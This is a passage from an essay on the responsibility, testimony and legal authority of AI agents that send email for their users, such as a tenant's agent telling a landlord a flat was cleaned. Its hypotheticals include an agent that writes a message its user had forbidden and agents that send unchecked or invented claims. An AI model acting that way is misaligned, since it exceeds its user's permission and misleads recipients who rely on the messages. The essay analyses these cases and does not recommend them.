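An example with invented figures shows how Ben's grounds can vary while the asserter stays the same. Suppose he is a large landlord and receives 100 emails from departing tenants, each claiming a professional clean. The tenants checked 60 of them before sending, and 95% of those are true. AI agents sent the other 40 without anyone checking, and 70% of those are true. If Ben knows these figures but can't tell which emails are which, his confidence in any one of them should be:

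0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.57 + 0.28 = 0.85

How confident the recipient needs to be before he pays depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose wrongly returning a deposit would cost him nine times as much as wrongly withholding one. At a confidence of 0.90, the expected losses are equal, because a 10% chance of the larger loss is as bad as a 90% chance of the smaller one. He should therefore return the deposit only if his confidence is above 0.90, and he shouldn't rely on any email if he can't tell where it came from.

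If Ben could tell which tenants had checked their emails, he would pay those 60 and ask the other 40 for a receipt. Because he can't, the other tenants' errors leave the careful ones worse off. He can't act on the careful tenants' emails, even though 57 of them were true and they included only 3 of the 15 false ones. He could rely on all the emails if tenants checked at least 80% of them, or if the unchecked ones were right at least 82.5% of the time.

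If all 100 tenants understood what they were permitting, so that each asserts what their email says, the figures would stay the same. The checked emails are more accurate because someone who knew about the flat looked at them, not because only they have asserters. The same goes for a single tenant. Ana asserts the sentence in version 2, where she would probably have noticed a false claim. If she understood the permission, she also asserts it in version 4, where nothing would have stopped a false claim.

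Changing who asserts without changing how the emails are written wouldn't help Ben either. If a new law made providers answerable for everything their AI agents wrote, the next day's emails would be as accurate as the previous day's. Providers might then improve their software, and that improvement would make the emails more reliable.

In version 3 or 4, Ben is in a worse position than the landlord with the figures, because he thinks Ana wrote the email. If he treats it as an email a tenant checked, he will put his confidence at 0.95 and pay. This is one reason to ask what senders should tell recipients. The exact date may mislead him further, because a person who writes "3 June" has usually looked it up or remembers it, but a language model can produce a date as easily as leave one out.

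The example also bears on Barnett's objection to reliabilism. Rebecca tells you that traffic is bad on one road, and Umar tells you that another road is clear. She is reliable and he isn't, but you have no reason to trust one over the other. Reliabilists who count the speaker's reliability have to say that you are justified in believing only Rebecca, which seems odd, since you can't tell the difference. Ben likewise has to put the same confidence, 0.85, in a checked email and an unchecked one. That seems right as an account of what he should do today. But the emails do differ in reliability, as the reliabilist says, and that is the difference Ben would most like to know about.

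### Passing a challenge back

Suppose Ben returns the deposit and assures his new tenant that the flat has been professionally cleaned. The tenant finds it filthy and asks what made him think it was clean. If Ana asserted that it had been professionally cleaned, Brandom's account allows Ben to refer the question to Ana. Nickel describes this "buck-passing" as one of the main arguments for the assurance view.

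Benjamin McMyler argues that purely evidential accounts can't explain this. If Ben had seen a van outside and inferred that cleaners had come, he would have had to defend the inference himself. He can refer the new tenant to Ana only because she took responsibility for the claim and offered it to him. The argument is persuasive about standing, even if an assurance adds little to the evidence.

Who asserted the sentence matters a great deal here. Ben can refer the new tenant's question to Ana in version 1, and also in versions 3 and 4 if she understood what she was permitting. But if she didn't understand, or had forbidden the message as in version 5, there may be nobody beyond Ben to ask, which would leave him to answer for something he passed on in good faith.

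Philosophers disagree about whether the new tenant could challenge Ana directly. Hinchman thinks that someone who merely overhears a statement can't demand reasons from the speaker, while Krista Lawlor thinks that bystanders have the same right as the person addressed. Nickel cites some evidence from John Turri that people don't usually give bystanders this right. But he suggests that privacy may explain this, since it is intrusive to question someone who wasn't talking to you. If so, the new tenant may simply have to go through Ben.

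Tracing claims to their origin also shows whether two sources are independent. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives the example of David, who thinks badly of Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has only one source. Now suppose that Ana's flatmate also has an AI agent, which writes to Ben about the same clean. Both agents may have read the same receipt, in which case Ben also has only one source. Human witnesses can usually say where they heard something, but finding an agent's source may require a log of the records it opened.

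### Socks instead of chocolate

Guido Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that proxy accounts can't provide the standing that conversation requires. Someone who causes a crash by driving drunk is accountable to society in general as well as to the victim. But if I promise to mow your lawn, I owe it to *you* to mow it, and if I tell you the bank opens on Sundays, I owe it to you that this is true. Löhr calls such obligations *directed*. He thinks we can't make sense of assertions and promises without them, and that it isn't enough to find a company responsible for the chatbot.

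Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that spends a year learning its user's preferences. If the user orders chocolate through it and gets socks, Amazon owes her an apology, and Alexa was only a proxy. But suppose she asks it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and explain that the device is still learning. Or suppose it wrongly tells her that the sun is shining. Amazon would have to answer for a defective product, but Löhr thinks it isn't responsible for each mistaken statement, because it can't predict or control what a learning system produces. Nobody then owes the user the explanation she expects.

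Löhr thinks we must either widen our idea of responsibility to cover the chatbot, or accept that it doesn't really speak and that we have no words for what it does. He prefers the first option. But Ben would gain little from it if the software has nothing to lose, which is why Butlin and Viebahn deny that such systems can assert.

The argument is most convincing for the conversations Löhr describes, in which a user talks to her own assistant and no one else is obviously party to the exchange. Ana's email is much more like the order for chocolate. Ben knows whom he is dealing with, and if the sentence is Ana's assertion, she is answerable to him in particular for its truth. In version 6, the letting company owes Ana an account of the £240 because she is the one it told about the damage. An obligation that arises through a proxy is still owed to a particular person, just as a shop owes a correction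 to a customer when its clerk gives her the wrong price.

Löhr's point about prediction and control is also too weak to support his conclusion. Lack of control can excuse someone from blame, but people don't escape a commitment just because they couldn't have foreseen the mistake. If the cleaning firm issued a receipt but never came, Ana could hardly have known, yet she would still owe Ben a correction. An employer can't predict every sentence her assistant will write either. To be committed by his letters, she only needs to have taken them on as her own.

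The gap remains where no one has undertaken to stand behind what the AI says. The company in Löhr's example sold the assistant as a companion and never did so for its remarks about the weather. Ana is in a similar position if she didn't know that her AI agent would state facts to strangers.

### The parrot and the person who vouches for it

Sparrow and Flenady find a gap on the side of belief as well, which they call the *testimony gap*. Their argument, which relies on Brandom's account of assertion, goes like this:

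1. To assert something is to do something for which one is responsible.
2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines can't assert anything or give testimony.
4. So a machine's output justifies a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

They call accepting this responsibility *vouching*. They think we overlook the gap because someone has usually vouched for a machine before we use it, so we are relying on a person when we think we are relying on the machine. Ben has made the opposite mistake, since he thinks he is relying on a person when he is relying at least partly on a machine.

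The last step seems too strong. Sparrow and Flenady themselves discuss Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. Brandom thinks the parrot is at most a measuring instrument, since it doesn't understand that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. But he allows that we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. Someone who has watched an AI agent get a thousand receipts right can likewise infer that the next one is probably right, even if nobody has vouched for it.

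Sparrow and Flenady can reply that this person is relying on her own judgement. She watched the machine, decided that it was accurate, and has to answer for that decision. This reply describes well where the responsibility lies, but it concedes that the output can be evidence. Even with such evidence, Ben can't pass a challenge on to the machine. So the testimony gap is much wider for standing than for belief.

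They also ask what it takes to vouch for a machine properly. It may be enough that a person has seen it prove reliable over time and that her peers consider her judgement sound. She needn't be able to explain how it works. The community decides what counts as good enough and can later revise that standard, as judges sometimes depart from earlier decisions.

By this standard, neither Ana nor the provider is ideally placed to vouch for the email, because Ana may never have tested the software and the provider, however extensively it may have done so, doesn't know whether cleaners came to her flat. Ana does know, so if she read the draft, she would be vouching for a sentence she can check and wouldn't need a view about the software.

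### Can Ana accept responsibility in advance?

The best reply for the proxy view is that a principal can accept responsibility before anyone knows what the proxy will say. A union does this for its negotiator, and Ana does it if she understands what she is permitting. She then vouches for the emails, in Sparrow and Flenady's sense, and takes on an obligation to each recipient, which Löhr says proxy accounts leave out. Ben can ask her for a reason, a correction or an apology, as he could if she had written the emails herself.

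The reply works for users who knew what they were accepting, and for most companies that use AI agents to write to customers. But it doesn't cover Ana if she misunderstood the setting. She would then have accepted nothing, and holding her to the claim would be the injustice that Sparrow and Flenady warn against.

Accepting responsibility also gives Ben little more reason to believe the emails. A person who signs blank cheques commits herself to paying, but this adds no money to her account. Similarly, if Ana vouches for emails that she won't read, Ben can complain to her about the invented sentence, but it is still false.

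When Ben does complain, Ana may also be unable to justify what the message said. Sparrow and Flenady borrow the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between justifying a claim and excusing oneself for it. If Ana says "my assistant wrote it", she offers an excuse, which gives Ben no reason to think that cleaners came. In version 3 she could justify the claim with the receipt, but in version 4 she has nothing to justify it with. A principal who accepts responsibility in advance can always promise to correct mistakes, but she can't promise to have reasons for sentences she hasn't seen.

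This becomes more serious as the number of messages grows. Ana can deal with one angry landlord. A business that sends 10,000 messages a day in its own name owes each recipient an answer, but if it employs only two people to deal with complaints, most recipients won't be able to get one. The company has still made the assertions, but it has arranged things so that it can't answer for them.

### Should Ben pay on an email he doubts?

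Ben's standing can affect what he should do even when it leaves his grounds for belief unchanged. In the example with 100 emails, his confidence was 0.85 and he needed 0.90, because a mistaken payment would cost him nine times as much as a mistaken refusal. Suppose the tenants accept responsibility for their emails, and Ben can expect to recover two-thirds of his loss from any tenant whose claim is false. A mistaken payment then costs him only three times as much as a mistaken refusal, and the confidence he needs falls to 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. His confidence of 0.85 is now enough for him to pay, although he has no more reason to think that any particular flat is clean.

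The benefit may be smaller in practice. A tenant who leaves a flat dirty may owe the landlord for cleaning under the tenancy agreement, whoever wrote the email, so Ben gains only what he couldn't have recovered otherwise. That gain also depends on whether the tenant can pay and whether a small claim is worth the trouble.

He faces a more awkward problem if he has learned that AI agents sometimes write to landlords without permission. If Ana authorised the email, he can hold her to the claim, so the lower figure may apply. But he may need the full 0.90 if she had forbidden it, because she then made no claim that he can hold her to. He can't tell the two emails apart, so he knows neither how likely the sentence is to be true nor how much protection he has if it is false.

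## What does the recipient need to be told about the sender?

Ben's difficulties start with the name at the bottom of the email. "Ana" leads him to think that she chose the sentences above it, when she may never have seen them. A fuller signature could give him four facts:

1. Software composed the message.
2. The software was writing on Ana's behalf.
3. Ana had authorised it to make statements of this kind.
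4. Ana had, or hadn't, checked the message before it went out.

A sender can disclose some of these and leave out the rest, and they help Ben with different problems.

### Three signatures

If the email is signed "Ana", Ben knows whom to ask about the cleaning, but he also assumes that she wrote the email and knew what it said. In version 2, where she read the draft, only the first assumption is wrong, and it does no more harm than a hidden ghostwriter does. In versions 3 and 4, both assumptions are wrong.

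Now suppose the email ends with "Ana's AI assistant". This tells Ben that software composed it, so he has reason to give the exact date less weight. He also learns that he is dealing with a proxy and whose proxy it is, as Ludwig's audience conditions require. But he still can't tell whether Ana read the draft. If all the tenants who sent the landlord those 100 emails had used AI and signed this way, the landlord's confidence in each email would stay at 0.85, because he still couldn't tell the checked emails from the unchecked ones.

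"Ana's AI assistant, not reviewed by Ana" would separate them, which is what the landlord needed. The words "not reviewed by Ana" mostly bear on reliability, but they also rule out that Ana made the sentence her own assertion by reading and sending it. She may still have committed herself in advance, and if so, she owes Ben the same answer as before. Similarly, executives who had "dictated but not read" typed under their letters still had to correct the mistakes.

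None of these signatures shows whether Ana authorised the message, which matters most for who is asserting. "Ana's AI assistant, not reviewed by Ana" would be accurate even in version 5, where Ana had forbidden the message. Adding "authorised to write about the tenancy" wouldn't help much, because the software itself would be making that claim. "Reviewed by Ana" has the same problem, since a language model can write it whether or not she opened the draft. Ben would have more reason to believe that line if the email program added it automatically from a record of what she had opened and approved.

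*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes something similar for authority. Recipients could automatically confirm that an AI agent has permission to act for a particular person, and under what conditions, instead of relying on appearances. Ben could then tell version 3 from version 5, but not from version 4, because permission to write about the deposit is no evidence that cleaners came.

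If a message leaves out the principal, readers may blame someone else for it. The thank-you email to Rob Pike named a model and a project but not the principal, and some readers blamed the company that had made the model. A sender can also disclose too much. In version 1, Ana dictated the sentence about the cleaning, so signing it "Ana's AI assistant" would give Ben a reason to doubt words that were entirely hers.

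### What Ana's conduct leads Ben to believe

Courts dealt with a version of Ben's problem long before email. Suppose a shopkeeper puts her nephew behind the counter and privately tells him not to promise refunds, but he promises a customer one anyway. The customer had no way of knowing about the instruction, so it would be unfair to let the shopkeeper use it to refuse the refund.

American law protects the customer through the doctrine of *apparent authority*. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the rules on people who act for others. Under that section, someone has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that the principal has empowered him to act for her, and if that belief is traceable to the principal's *manifestations*, meaning things she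 said or did. The shopkeeper is bound by her nephew's promise because she put him behind the counter.

*Actual* authority also depends on a reasonable belief that comes from the principal's conduct, but the proxy must be the one who holds it. The nephew would have actual authority to promise refunds if he reasonably believed that his aunt wanted him to. This requirement is hard to apply to software, which may not believe anything. Apparent authority depends on what Ben believes, so it seems to suit AI agents better.

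The doctrine would also help Ben, who can't see whether Ana authorised the email. *AI Agents and the Law* explains that principals are responsible for managing how much authority their agents appear to have, which shifts the risk away from the third party. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) justifies this by arguing that third parties could never rely on agents if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disavow the others. Without the doctrine, Ana could keep the deposit if the email worked and disown the email if Ben complained.

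Courts might not apply the doctrine to software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents under the common law, though some scholars dispute this. The JOLT Digest describes the traditional view that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, Ana's email would be hers much as a letter from her printer would be, and Ben might not need apparent authority. But it is less clear what the view implies for version 5, where the program did what she had told it not to do.

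Even if the doctrine applies, it requires that Ana did something that led to Ben's belief. The doctrine fits badly when the email is signed "Ana", because Ben thinks he is reading her own words and so has no belief about anyone's authority to act for her.

When a message is signed "Ana's AI assistant", the recipient believes it comes from an assistant acting for Ana, but the software wrote the signature. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for American federal courts, states that apparent agency cannot arise "solely from the acts of the alleged agent". The principal must have caused the belief, whether or not she meant to. The person who relied on the belief must also have had good reason to do so and have lost something as a result.

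Ben can point to the address as evidence that the software writes for Ana. The email came from her account, and she gave the software access to that account, much as an employer might give an assistant a stack of headed paper. But Ben never saw her do this, and he knows that strangers sometimes break into mailboxes. The kind of access she gave also matters. If she let the software search her mail but not send any, she did nothing to suggest to outsiders that it spoke for her. But if she let it send mail from her address without asking her, Ben's belief that it writes for her is a natural result of what she did.

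So handing over a mailbox with permission to send is plausibly enough, at least for ordinary messages like a request for a deposit, but handing over the mailbox alone isn't. If the email offered to sell Ana's car to Ben for £1, he ought to phone her first. His case would be strongest if the assistant had written to him before. For example, if it had arranged the final inspection last month and Ana had turned up at the time it gave, her conduct would have shown him that it spoke for her.

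Some rules also cover carelessness. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Ostensible authority defined*, it is enough that a principal "by want of ordinary care" allows a third person to believe that someone has authority. According to Open Casebook, a related doctrine called *estoppel* can make a principal liable if she carelessly caused the mistaken belief, or if she knew about it and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it. In version 5, Ana might have been careless if she told the software not to write to Ben but left it able to. Once she finds the email in her Sent folder and realises that Ben has believed it, keeping quiet could make her liable even if she had been careful until then.

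Companies give recipients much more evidence of a sender's authority. Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* points out that customer service chatbots have a branded interface and an official role, so customers have little reason to check what they are told. Apparent authority depends on what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do, regardless of its private instructions. A tenant who gets an email about an inspection from the letting company's address has no reason to question whether the sender is allowed to write about inspections.

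The law may hold people to messages that they haven't asserted. A user who turned off approval without understanding the consequences hasn't endorsed what the agent sends. But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that settings and permission toggles could count as evidence of express authority, and that a user who repeatedly lets an AI agent do a certain kind of task may have given it implied authority. A court might look at what Ana clicked and not at what she thought it meant. If Ben recovered his money because her conduct had misled him, Ana would have been held accountable, but it wouldn't follow that she had told him that cleaners came.

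### Can a disclaimer cancel the commitment?

Ana might want a signature that protects her. Suppose the email asks Ben to return the deposit because the flat was professionally cleaned on 3 June, and one of these lines appears underneath:

- "Not reviewed by Ana."
- "This message may contain errors."
- "Ana accepts no responsibility for anything in this message."

"Not reviewed by Ana" describes how the email was produced and doesn't retract anything it says. The warning about errors gives Ben a reason to be less confident, and perhaps it also weakens the claim a little, as "I think" does. But someone who says "I think the cleaners came on 3 June" still owes her listener a correction if they didn't come that day.

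The last line is meant to cancel the commitment altogether, which is sometimes possible. If a person passes on a rumour and adds that she isn't saying it's true, nobody can hold her to it, but she can't expect people to act on her word either. Ana's email gives the cleaning as the reason Ben should pay. If she isn't claiming that cleaners came, he can ignore the sentence about it and keep the money until he sees evidence. If she would object, "But I told you it was cleaned", she is still relying on having told him.

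A disclaimer therefore can't remove Ana's commitment while she still asks Ben to take her word. She can send him a claim that he is free to ignore, or one that she has to answer for, but she can't reasonably demand that he believe a claim she refuses to defend.

It would be better to give Ben something to rely on other than Ana's word. The email could say, "Ana's AI assistant found the attached receipt for a professional clean on 3 June. Ana hasn't checked it." Ana would then be like Hinchman's speaker, who tells her listener not to take her word for something and names a book. Ben could look at the receipt or phone the cleaning firm. Ana would still have to correct the email if the software had made up the receipt, but she would be asking Ben to trust her about much less.

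Disclaimers may be more effective against apparent authority, because the doctrine depends on what the recipient can reasonably believe. If the email began "This assistant can't agree to anything for Ana", Ben could hardly argue that the assistant had accepted his offer to return half the deposit. But a notice about agreements wouldn't affect the claim about the cleaning.

Companies can rely less on disclaimers than Ana can. If Cursor had put "Answers may be wrong" under its support emails, customers would still have needed to find out how many devices they could use. A company that makes an AI agent its main source of answers is asking customers to rely on those answers, even if it adds a disclaimer.

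### How readers respond to being told

Senders have a practical reason not to disclose that they used AI, because recipients may trust them less. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which disclosure consistently reduced trust, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks included communications, data analysis and art, and the people who had used AI included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

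Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to participants seeing the use of AI as less legitimate. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory didn't prevent this loss, and trust also fell when participants already knew about the AI before the person disclosed it. But hiding the use of AI is risky. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that being found out seems to reduce trust even more.

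In a study closer to Ana's email, Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman (2025) surveyed 1,100 professionals about congratulatory messages that managers had written with AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *Study shows using AI in workplace emails can damage trust*, the help ranged from light grammar corrections to heavy drafting, and participants rated both the message and the sender. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that participants found AI-assisted writing professional, but that managers risked seeming less trustworthy if they used medium or high levels of help.

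Participants also judged their own use of AI more leniently than other people's. In CORDIS's *Should AI write your work emails?*, Coman explains that people rated their own use similarly whether they had used a little or a lot, but the amount mattered when they rated somebody else's. So Ana may sincerely feel that her use of AI isn't worth mentioning when Ben would want to know about it, which is a reason not to leave disclosure entirely to the sender's judgement.

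Other results are less discouraging. In an earlier study, *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, Coman and Cardon showed 887 working adults three types of message, written by either ChatGPT or Google's AI. Participants generally viewed the messages favourably whether or not they were told about the AI. This may be because the questions were about the messages, whereas in their later study Cardon and Coman also asked about the manager who sent them. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared disclosures of AI use in news writing with different levels of detail, and found that not all of them reduced trust.

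These studies measure how much people trust a sender, or how sincere or professional she seems, not what a recipient is entitled to. Congratulations are valuable mainly because somebody means them, so a manager who leaves them to software removes much of their value. But a claim about cleaners can be true even if the sender doesn't care about it. Even if Ben thinks less of Ana for using AI, he still has the same right to a correction.

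Readers' loss of trust may not reflect the risk of error. If they disapprove of AI because it seems illegitimate, they may penalise a tenant who checked every line of her draft as much as one who never opened it. A label that said only "written with AI" would then hurt the careful tenant without helping Ben tell her apart from the careless one. Saying whether she had checked the draft would at least give him a reason to treat her differently.

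The experiments by Schilke and Reimann and by Cardon and Coman were about people who used AI as a tool for their own work. Readers may react differently when software sends a message that its user hasn't read, perhaps by blaming the software. In 2020, Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung studied conversations in a messaging app that suggested short replies. When a conversation went badly, participants gave the AI some of the blame that they would otherwise have given the other person. But those suggestions were far simpler than an email from a present-day agent. Even if Ben blamed the software, this would only show how he felt, and Ana might still owe him a correction.

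### Do the rules require a name?

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one. Some older systems have a grace period until 2 December, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that it covers only machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

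The article itself requires disclosure only that the recipient is dealing with a machine. While the European Commission was still drafting its guidance, Conventus Law noted that the Act doesn't use the word "agent". Under the Commission's final *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), AI agents that deal with other people, for instance by managing correspondence, must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that disclosed the machine but not the person it acts for would therefore be going against official guidance, but it isn't settled whether it would be breaking the law.

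In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests an AI label at the top of an email and considers the word "assistant" too vague by itself. So "Ana's AI assistant" should be acceptable, but "Ana's assistant" isn't. A notice only in the terms and conditions isn't enough either. The duty falls on the provider, even though Ana's use of the software is purely personal.

Under the guidelines, a message needs no label if a person has "properly reviewed" and sent it, but the possibility of human review isn't enough. So the provider needn't label the email in version 2, but should label those in versions 3 and 4. A user who clicks "Allow" without opening the draft has hardly reviewed it properly, so her email seems to need a label too. If every provider complied, Ben could assume that a person had written or read any email without a label. But the guidelines don't require a label to state what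 the AI agent may say for Ana or whether she has checked the message.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses that the bot is a bot avoids liability and doesn't have to say whose it is.

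This law probably wouldn't apply to Ana's email even if Ben lived in California. It defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the activity doesn't come from a person, and Ana may write most of her own mail. Returning a deposit isn't obviously a sale either. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required bots to identify themselves at first contact, whatever their users intended, and to answer truthfully when people asked whether they were human. In August 2025, a committee held the bill back.

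On 28 September 2026, California's governor signed a law about customer service chatbots. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present such a chatbot as human. The business must also disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable customer would probably be misled. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year.

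The new law doesn't require the chatbot to name its principal, though customers normally know whose website they are on. It does more for accountability by requiring the business to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes or arrange an appointment within one business day. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who never reaches a human can't sue under it.

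California requires a live human voice to introduce calls from devices that dial numbers and play recordings, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the 2025 bill. Before the recording starts, the voice must give the name, address and telephone number of any business the call represents. The person who answers then knows where to complain, which she wouldn't learn from a notice that she was talking to a bot.
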